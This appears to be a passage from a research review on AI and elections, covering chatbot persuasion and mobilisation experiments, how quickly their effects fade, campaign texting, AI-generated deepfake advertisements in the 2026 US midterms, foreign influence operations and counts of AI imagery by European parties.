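An effect of 10 points would matter less if any competent human could achieve it. Earlier work by Kalla and a different group found Claude 3.5 about as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. Chen and colleagues tested newer models and found them more persuasive than advertisements. One of their experiments concerned cheaper college tuition for immigrants in the United States illegally. Talking with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported it by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. These numbers are larger than effects measured on a 0 to 100 scale, partly because a person who moves from "neutral" to slight support counts as a full supporter.

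The comparison favours AI in one respect, because participants spent much more time with the chatbot than with the video. A typical conversation had seven exchanges, in which the chatbot wrote over 600 words. The comparison shows what a campaign could gain if people were willing to talk, but a campaign can show a short video to many people who would never start a conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a better chance. They ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about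 eight paid hours researching them. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
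| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems did better because they produced more text. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

Writing long messages quickly is an advantage only where people will read them. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way, typing to strangers who could not see or hear them. AI's lead over them in text therefore does not prove that it would be more persuasive than a canvasser at the door or a friend the voter trusts.

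### Persuading and mobilising

Someone who agrees with a campaign may still do nothing for it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults were asked to sign real petitions for causes including proportional representation, the treatment of pigs, and the right of asylum seekers to work. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and clicked the button.

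The conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. In the first experiment, people also gave an average of about 8 pence more to the organisation behind it.

How much a chatbot changed people's opinions had no clear relation to how much it increased petition signing. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither is distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies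 raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

With so few conditions to compare, the true correlations could be much higher. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The result is a good reason not to infer actions from opinions, but it does not prove that the two are unrelated.

Opinions moved mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, whereas the additional signatures came mostly from those who did. For example, a woman who has wanted better treatment of pigs for years but never acted on it may sign after talking to a chatbot, even though her opinion hasn't changed. A man who thinks the subject is silly may raise his support from 20 to 35 out of 100 after hearing the facts and still refuse to sign. A study that measured only opinions or only signatures would miss one of these effects.

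Political scientists distinguish *persuasion*, in the narrow sense of changing which candidate a voter supports, from *mobilisation*, which means getting existing supporters to vote. Campaigns treat them as separate jobs. If a campaign persuades a voter to switch from its opponent, the gap between the candidates changes by two votes. If it mobilises a supporter who would have stayed at home, the gap changes by one, but supporters may be much easier to influence. AI could therefore affect elections through turnout even if party loyalty prevents it from changing many minds.

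Signing a petition is easier than voting, however. Participants could sign on the same screen immediately after the conversation, while a voter may have to remember a conversation for weeks and then travel to a polling station. The results also may not apply to every kind of campaign, because none of the ten petitions supported a typical right-wing cause, such as lower taxes or less immigration.

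### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, the team that ran the contest with human experts surveyed its participants again, in most cases ten months after they had talked about a policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

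Some of the effect remained months later, which is evidence that at least some participants had really changed their minds. People who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have little reason to keep doing so for that long. But a conversation early in a campaign would lose most of its effect before election day, as early canvassing did in Kalla and Broockman's experiments.

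The effect on action may fade even sooner. In one experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while professional canvassers raised donations by only 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus, and neither group gave detectably more than people who had heard no appeal.

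Repeated conversations might prolong or strengthen an effect. This is difficult to study, as *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found with partisan news. A short article or video could influence people for up to a week, but detecting whether the effects of several add up would have required an unrealistic number of participants.

### Will voters talk to a campaign's chatbot?

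Participants in these paid experiments often stayed longer than they had to, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. But they had signed up for a study and set aside the time, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected campaign message may be busy or uninterested.

American campaigns tried such messages in the 2026 midterm elections. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human usually writes and sends the opening text, and a chatbot takes over when someone replies. Convos, a company that sells this service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026. Another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5% to 10% of recipients reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts.

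If these figures are right, between 0.5% and 2% of the people a campaign contacts have a conversation about as long as the ones researchers studied. The firms benefit from making their product sound successful, and people who reply are presumably more interested in politics than those who don't.

Campaigns sometimes use the chatbots for purposes other than persuasion. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but had his campaign use it to text voters. He told CBS News that he wanted people to feel listened to (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Campaigns also learn from such conversations what voters care about, which may help them choose their messages even if nobody changes their mind.

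AI also loses much of its advantage over good human persuaders in text messages. The head of Convos advises campaigns to have their chatbots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, because nobody wants long political texts any more. The experiments with human experts suggest that AI restricted to short messages persuades about as well as a very good debater. If so, a campaign would benefit mainly from being able to afford thousands of such debaters at once.

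Voters may judge a campaign more harshly for using AI at all. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied at random in whether a person or a chatbot would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

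People disliked outreach that used AI and outreach that openly aimed to persuade them. On a seven-point scale, they rated outreach by a chatbot as less acceptable than outreach by a person, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organisation and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An open intention to persuade had similar effects and was much more likely to make people feel that the campaign threatened their freedom to think for themselves. AI and persuasive intent did not reinforce each other's effects, and in the UK, using AI did less additional harm when people already knew that the campaign wanted to persuade them.

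But AI did not make people less willing to take part. Average willingness was slightly below the middle of the scale regardless of who or what would be talking to them. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted more favourably to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description that most participants read in well under a minute, not how people respond when a campaign actually contacts them. Their results suggest that a campaign could persuade some people through AI but lose goodwill among the much larger number who only hear that it uses chatbots.

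### From one conversation to an electorate

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how far a message moves each person and too little on how many people it reaches. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until the election, and 2% of voters have had the conversation. The average shift across the electorate is

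10 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.08 points.

The assumption of 2% is generous for campaign texting. It matches the upper end of Vector Political's figures and supposes that the campaign has texted every voter. Other assumptions give different results:

| Case | Effect after the conversation | Share that lasts | Voters reached | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 points | 40% | 2% | 0.08 points |
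| Fewer people reply | 10 points | 40% | 0.5% | 0.02 points |
| Conversation up to ten months before the vote | 10 points | 14% | 2% | 0.03 points |
| Preference between candidates, as in Lin and colleagues' US experiment | 3.9 points | 33% | 2% | 0.03 points |
| A chatbot that many voters already use | 10 points | 40% | 20% | 0.80 points |

Making the chatbot more persuasive changes these results less than reaching more people does. Even the most persuasive system that Hackenburg and colleagues considered, at 15.9 points, would raise the starting figure only to 0.13, while reaching ten times as many people would raise it to 0.8. Campaigns can't easily reach that many people by text. The owner of a popular chatbot already has the audience, but could influence it this way only if users asked about politics and the owner slanted the answers.

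A shift of 0.08 points is too small to matter in most elections, but not all. If 0.08% of 5 million voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 8,000 votes, though a shift in average opinion might not change that many votes. A campaign could have a larger effect with the same number of conversations by focusing on persuadable voters, as Working America did.

### A field experiment that could settle it

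The most direct test of whether the laboratory results hold outside the laboratory would be to repeat Kalla and Broockman's field experiments with a chatbot. Texting a random half of a list of voters and comparing how the two halves voted would not work, because hardly anybody replies. If a conversation changes the vote of 2 people in 100, but only 2% of the people texted have one, the two halves would differ by 0.04 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take about 25 million voters in each half.

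A better design makes the random choice after people have replied. Everyone gets the same opening text. Among those who answer, a computer assigns half to a chatbot that argues for a candidate and half to one that talks about something else, such as local parks. Both groups then consist of people willing to talk, so the many who ignored the text no longer hide the effect. The number needed in each group is approximately

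*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect to be detected, as a proportion. The two numbers in brackets set the usual standards of proof, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. The 0.25 applies if voters are evenly split. For an effect of 2 percentage points, *n* is 9,800.

The researchers would need 19,600 people to report how they voted. If 30% of those who talked with a chatbot answered a survey after the election, about 65,000 would have to start a conversation. At a reply rate of 5% to 10%, the researchers would have to text between 650,000 and 1.3 million voters. That is a large experiment, but Vector Political alone sent more texts than that in half a year. Using what people said about their vote before the conversation would reduce the numbers needed.

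The survey should seem unrelated to the texts, so that people do not try to please the campaign. American researchers could measure turnout without a survey, because public records show who voted. They could add a third group that talks with human volunteers, to learn whether AI does better than the campaign's existing methods. They could also start some conversations in spring and others in October, to see how much of any effect lasts.

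If vote choice moved by 2 points among people who had talked with the chatbot, the laboratory results would have held up in their most important test, although texting would still reach few voters. If only turnout moved, campaigns would have reason to send chatbots to their own supporters but not to opposing voters. If neither moved, the 10-point effects on policy opinions would seem to occur mainly when people are paid to have the conversation.

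## What synthetic media has done in election campaigns

AI-made video became an ordinary part of political advertising in the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Researchers kept fairly good records of who paid for it, but there is much less evidence about how it affected voters, and most of that evidence comes from experiments on older deepfakes.

### Counting AI advertisements in the US midterms

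The best running count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks political advertising in the United States. By late May it had found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April. The group published an update on 4 September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Its October figures are in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the details.

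| Date of release | Advertisements found | Spending on them | From Republican or conservative sponsors | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 15 October | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 73% |

The researchers look for advertisements with an AI disclaimer and follow news reports about those without one. They also use reports from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising and estimates what each advertisement cost to run. Wesleyan's coders flag anything that looks AI-made, and the team then checks it.

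This method misses many uses of AI. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and Greenwood counts only 30 states that require one. An AI-made handshake that replaces stock footage is harder to notice than a faked version of an opponent, and scripts written with AI leave no visible trace. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83% of political consultants used AI tools at work at least once a week.

The method also affects the percentages. In May the coders had barely started, so the list consisted mainly of advertisements that carried a disclaimer or had made the news. Once the coders were searching for AI images themselves, they could find more of the unlabelled ones. The growing share without a disclaimer may therefore reflect better searching as much as any change in what campaigns did, and some of the increase from 33 to 164 is probably due to the search too. Because deepfakes of opponents attract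 reporters, attacks may also make up a larger share of the list than of campaigns' actual AI use.

Many outlets repeated the $137 million figure, which covers spending on AI-generated political ads up to 11 October. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, and Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, both took it from Wesleyan, so their articles do not confirm it independently.

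After the election, Deck (2026) reported a larger total, $187 million, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not explain who tracked the advertisements or how. Deck also describes it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, and $187 million is at least 3,740 times that, so the new figure may well continue Wesleyan's count.

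Subtracting the October total from the election-day total is valid only if both were compiled by the same method. If they were, sponsors spent another $50 million between 11 October and election day, or about $2.2 million a day, up from about $1.5 million a day between the September and October counts. An increase of this size is plausible at the end of a campaign, though some of the extra money may belong to older advertisements that researchers identified late.

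Neither total measures how much campaigns spent on deception, because an advertisement counts in full even if AI supplied only a few seconds of background. Both totals cover the cost of showing the advertisements but not of making them. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all advertising for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so the AI advertisements found by then account for roughly 2% of that spending.

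Campaigns clearly began to use AI video on a large scale between the 2024 and 2026 elections. Wesleyan described its AI tracking in May 2026 as a new line of analysis, so its 2024 figure may be low because the search was less thorough. But that can hardly explain a rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

### Deception and ridicule

Nearly half of the advertisements show an AI-made version of a real politician, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. These AI-made politicians do very different things from one advertisement to another.

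Some AI advertisements glorify the candidate who paid for them. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes two from California, both too fantastical to be mistaken for news footage. Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman while running for mayor of Los Angeles, and Steve Hilton appeared as a gladiator while running for governor.

Some synthetic advertisements make fun of an opponent. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes one about Sherrod Brown, a former Ohio senator who was trying to return to the Senate. A realistic fake Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabs at the leftover cake and pockets a noisemaker, while the hostess complains that he won't leave. The party never happened, but the advertisement does not depend on viewers believing it did. Like a political cartoon, it uses an invented scene to express an opinion, in this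 case that Brown has been in politics too long.

An advertisement about Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, is harder to defend as a joke. It shows her walking with Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, and reminding him not to say the word "affordable". Walker found no record of her saying this, and the advertisement carried no disclaimer. A viewer who mistakes the fake for a real recording would see it as evidence that the two politicians are hiding their plans.

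Realism alone does not separate the two kinds. An AI advertisement in Michigan showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A viewer might realise that the scene was never filmed and still think that El-Sayed sympathises with terrorists. A group in Oklahoma spent more than $200,000 on a television advertisement that put the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Few voters would care whether the two had ever posed like that, but the picture suggests a closeness that may not exist.

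A fake can therefore mislead viewers about whether an event took place or about the candidate. The Brown advertisement could mislead some viewers about the party, but not about anything that matters to their vote. The El-Sayed advertisement could leave viewers believing something false about him even if they know the event it shows never happened. A "made with AI" label addresses only whether the event is real, so it might not correct the insinuation about El-Sayed. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, similarly warned Rogelberg that voters may absorb misinformation from advertisements they recognise as AI.

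In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he or she never said. Of the same group, 84% also rejected an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Such a voice need not deceive anyone about what the candidate thinks, so part of the objection is apparently to imitation itself.

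Some targets of synthetic media have challenged the people who post it. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, a demand to stop posting AI advertisements about her.

### James Talarico in Texas

Several AI fakes in the Texas Senate race depicted James Talarico. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading his old posts. In June, PolitiFact examined AI advertisements by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, that distorted his words and positions.

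Talarico's opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, then released a fake of his own. According to Rogelberg, it shows an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender. The crayon is obvious ridicule. But Talarico often speaks about his Christian faith, so a viewer could easily believe he had said something like the fabricated monologue. Combining the two lets a campaign defend the whole video as satire even though part of it misrepresents what the candidate has said.

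Talarico replied that he had tried to ban such deepfakes by law "because they are misleading". He also used the fakes as an argument for his candidacy, running an advertisement titled "Made by humans, not AI".

The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports that Paxton bought almost no advertising between 8 and 27 September, apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with his party. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the race. Paxton posted his fake on X, and it probably reached many Texans through people who shared it and news reports that condemned it.

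Talarico won in November although his opponents had far more advertising. According to Wesleyan's figures, the pro-Democratic side accounted for 27% of the spending in early October and 33% later in the month.

### Why the result does not measure the effect

The election result cannot show whether the fakes hurt Talarico, because an advertisement's effect is the difference between the result with it and the result without it, and nobody can observe the second. For example, if he won by 4 points (an invented figure), the fakes might have reduced his margin from 5 points, or they might have backfired and raised it from 3.

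Other factors in the race, such as the candidates' records, the other advertising and the national mood, also affected the result. Adding up many races does not remove this problem. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that Democrats seemed well placed for the midterms, and about four fifths of the AI advertisements came from Republicans. If voters across the country swung 4 points towards the Democrats and each AI advertisement won back 1 point for the Republican who ran it, Republicans with AI advertisements would still do 3 points worse than before. Someone relying on a simple tally would wrongly conclude that the advertisements had hurt them.

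Campaigns also choose where to advertise, and if they use their most striking videos in races they fear losing, those videos will be correlated with defeat even if they help. Pratt and Hilton both lost, but they were Republicans running in Los Angeles and California, where Republicans usually lose.

NPR reported in late November that AI advertisements had not swayed voters. This is plausible, because ordinary advertisements barely do. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 people watched 49 advertisements. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. There is no obvious reason why generating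 the images with AI should make the average advertisement much more persuasive.

However, a fake that convinces people that a bribe or secret plan is real might have a larger effect than the average attack. Researchers could test this by having a streaming service show the fake to some randomly chosen households in a district, the same accusation made without AI to others, and neither to the rest.

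### A recording in Slovakia and a video in Buenos Aires

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election shows why people worry most about fakes in the last hours of a campaign. Two days before the vote on 30 September, an audio recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the conversation had never taken place, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had been used. But Slovakia bans campaigning in the media for 48 hours before a vote, which made it hard to respond to the recording publicly.

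Šimečka's party finished second with 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 23%. Some foreign commentators called this the first election decided by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that this explanation overlooks conditions in Slovakia. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and the press, and politicians had spent months telling them that opponents would steal the election. The recording was consistent with what its audience had already heard from people they trusted.

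Nobody can estimate the recording's effect from the gap between the polls and the result, because polls can miss by several points for ordinary reasons. Even exit polls, which question people who have just voted, wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead.

On 17 May 2025, the evening before Buenos Aires elected half of its city legislature, a fake video spread on X in which the former president Mauricio Macri seemed to announce that his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, was withdrawing and to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Lospennato had not withdrawn. Macri denounced the video, and the electoral court ordered X to remove it. Adorni won the next day with about 30% of the vote, and Lospennato came third with about 16%.

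The gap was so large that the video almost certainly did not decide who came first. But it shows how a fake can influence a vote without persuading anyone to prefer a different candidate. A Lospennato supporter who believed that she had left the race and wanted to follow Macri's advice would have had good reason to switch. The lie also had to last only until the polls closed, so findings that persuasion fades within weeks do not make this kind of fake less worrying. A quick and credible denial can largely counter it, and in this case the denials came the same night.

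### The review of 78 election deepfakes

Famous cases are a poor guide to typical ones. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in a database of AI use in elections that WIRED magazine compiled during 2024. For each, they asked whether its makers meant to deceive and how much similar content would have cost to make without AI.

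Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For instance, some campaigns used AI to translate a candidate's speech, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid being identified and punished by the government. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have produced similar material without AI for at most a few hundred dollars, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone who knows Photoshop. The makers of one video in the database had in fact used an actor instead of AI.

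Some sceptics conclude that demand for misinformation matters more than its supply. PolitiFact reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 US election. It found that misleading claims relied mostly on text and on real images taken out of context, and that the AI fakes that spread most supported stories already in circulation.

The review covers only cases that journalists collected, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, which may include the most convincing ones. The cost estimate also treats each fake separately. A national party can easily spend a few hundred dollars on one video, but that price would deter a local activist or a campaign that wants a new video every week. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI attack advertisements between April and mid-October 2026, according to Raw Story. He could have made them all with actors and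 editors, but he might not have gone to the trouble.

The 2024 cases also predate the technology of 2026. Erika Franklin Fowler, another director of the Wesleyan project, said it would be hard to tell that some midterm advertisements used AI without a disclaimer. Better technology does not weaken the claim about demand, but it does weaken the claim that a cheap actor could do as well, since few actors can pass for James Talarico.

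### Covert operations before and after AI

Unlike most campaign advertisements, influence operations hide their sponsors, so researchers seldom know when the people behind one began to use AI or what they produced before then.

A rare exception is DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as a news site in Washington. It filled its pages with articles taken from other outlets, mixed with invented stories that served Russian interests. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles and carelessly left some of their instructions in the published text. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could therefore date the change and compare the site before and after it.

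After the site began using AI, it published more than twice as many articles per day and covered a wider range of subjects. American adults who read articles from before and after the change found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. These results support the concern that AI can help propagandists publish more without making their articles less convincing.

It is unclear how much the additional articles achieved, because the study measured what the site published, not how many people read it or what they believed afterwards. Comparing two periods on one site also cannot rule out other explanations, such as a larger budget that arrived at the same time. The operation's greatest success came from one false story rather than the volume of articles. In late 2023, DCWeekly helped spread the claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with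 American aid, which reached its audience through several US politicians who repeated it. The other articles may have helped by making the site look like a real newspaper.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation's attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them.

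This partly answers the sceptics' objection that AI cannot attract an audience. A short-staffed editor with pages to fill may accept a free article from a stranger, and readers then see it in an outlet they trust. But small outlets have small audiences, and OpenAI's report shows only that the operators placed stories, not that the stories changed anyone's opinion. Using AI also made the operation easier to catch in one respect, because the operators used the systems of a company that was watching for them. Operators can avoid that risk by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

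### What experiments have found

Experiments on political deepfakes give different results for belief in the fake, opinion of its victim, opinion of its sponsor and trust in general.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports experiments with 5,750 Americans on whether people believe political deepfakes. The researchers hired an impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, turned the performances into deepfakes about invented scandals, and placed them in an imitation news feed. Other participants heard an audio recording or read a headline about the same scandals.

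In one experiment, nearly half of the participants who saw a deepfake of an invented scandal believed the scandal was real, and about as many believed it when they had only read or heard about it. In a second experiment, participants tried to tell real videos from deepfakes. Partisans' mistakes depended much more on which party the clip embarrassed when the video was real than when it was a deepfake. They often rejected real videos because they did not want to believe them.

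This strongly supports the sceptics, but the researchers made their deepfakes with tools from about 2020, and viewers who noticed something odd may have trusted the video less. Repeating the study with today's tools could show whether a flawless fake is more convincing than a headline, and would be the most direct test of the argument from fabricated evidence.

In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) made a deepfake in which Sybrand Buma, a leading Dutch Christian Democrat, seems to joke about the crucifixion. They showed 278 participants either the deepfake or an unaltered video. Those who saw the deepfake liked Buma less, but on the whole they did not think worse of his party. A small group of religious participants who had good reason to take offence did think worse of the party as well.

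The experiment shows that a well-chosen fake can hurt its victim right after people watch it. The finding about the religious group is fragile because it rests on so few participants, and the experiment did not test whether the damage lasted or survived a correction. Buma's fake joke was also designed to offend his own supporters. Most midterm attack advertisements instead portray Democrats the way Republicans already see them, which probably pleases people who would never have voted for the victim and does not sway the rest.

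A campaign that fakes its opponent risks its own reputation, but one study found little damage to parties that deceived people with AI. Almost everyone in the consultants' survey condemned the practice, but it is easier to condemn it in general than to turn against one's own party. *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans in total. Participants disliked deceptive uses of AI much more than uses such as drafting text or reaching voters. Yet when they learned that a party had deceived people with AI, they did not rate that party substantially lower. Instead, they became more willing to support stopping AI development.

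If this holds in real campaigns, a party that makes a deepfake keeps whatever it gains, while people blame the technology and perhaps politics as a whole. It also helps explain why campaigns ran so many advertisements of a kind that 95% of voters call unacceptable. Researchers attribute part of the difference between the parties to Democratic voters being more critical of AI, which means a Democratic candidate who uses it has more to lose.

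Some evidence suggests that voters like AI advertising less. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. But this preference does not necessarily affect how people vote, and negative advertisements can work even when people dislike them.

Synthetic media may also reduce trust. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to think "I don't know what to believe anymore" and give up on facts. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) tested an early form of this concern by showing 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Only about one in six believed that Obama had said it, but about a third were unsure. People who saw a version that did not reveal the video was fake were more often unsure,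 and those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so the evidence linking uncertainty to distrust is weaker than the evidence for the video's effect. Some distrust of news on social media may be sensible, but it is harmful when people disbelieve what is true. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that people who had read a warning about deepfakes were more likely to dismiss real political videos as fake, and were no better at telling real videos from fake ones.

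Viewers who want to check a suspicious video have few good ways to do it. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

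## Whether populist campaigns use and gain from AI more than others

When Kieslich and colleagues asked people to imagine how AI might harm the news, many described harm done by populist or right-wing parties. There is strong European evidence that the populist radical right uses generative AI more than other politicians do. This group of anti-immigration parties includes Alternative for Germany (AfD) and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV) in the Netherlands. Left-wing populists seem to use it little. There is some evidence that radical-right parties use AI more deceptively than others, but hardly any that it wins them more support than it would win other parties.

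### Why populists might favour AI

Populists need images of a good people and the threats to it, and an image generator can produce both in minutes. Before the 2024 European elections, the AfD politician Maximilian Krah filled his TikTok account with AI-generated images of fictional German families and fictional nationalist demonstrations. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025), 28 videos with AI-made cover images drew more than 1.3 million views. AI also helps when no suitable photograph exists. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) describes users generating scenes of crimes by migrants.

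Populists also tend to distrust the mainstream media and to publish directly to their followers. A party can post a photograph of a riot on its own Facebook page without a newspaper's picture editor asking where it came from.

Populists may also face a smaller penalty for breaking norms. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) reported that Identity and Democracy, a European alliance that included France's National Rally and Italy's Lega, used AI images that year despite signing a code of conduct on their use. In Germany, the established parties refuse to govern with the AfD, so it has no coalition partners to offend. But the penalty may be small for all parties, since those that deceived people with AI lost little support in the American experiments by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke.

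Most of these reasons also apply to the left. A left-wing populist could just as easily generate pictures of greedy landlords and hungry children. If populism itself explains the use of AI, left-wing populists should also use it heavily.

### Counts by party

Researchers have counted AI images by party in France, Germany and the Netherlands. For *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) searched the official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions. *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) and *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026) cover the German federal election of February 2025. The main source for the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 is *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026) by HEIO, a consortium that monitors election interference. The University of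 Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) gives early figures for the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026.

| Election | Count | Material examined | AI posts or images | Who posted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | Romano and colleagues | Websites and six platforms, two months | 51 | Reconquête 33, Les Patriotes 9, National Rally 7, two other parties 1 each |
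| Germany, 2025 | Geise and colleagues | Instagram accounts of major parties and youth wings, six weeks | 68 of 1,868 | AfD 39, Social Democrats' youth wing 13, Christian Social Union 8, others 8 |
| Germany, 2025 | Kruschinski and Votta | Facebook and Instagram accounts of 37 parties, four weeks | 945 of 68,994 | AfD 497, other major parties 267, minor parties 181 |
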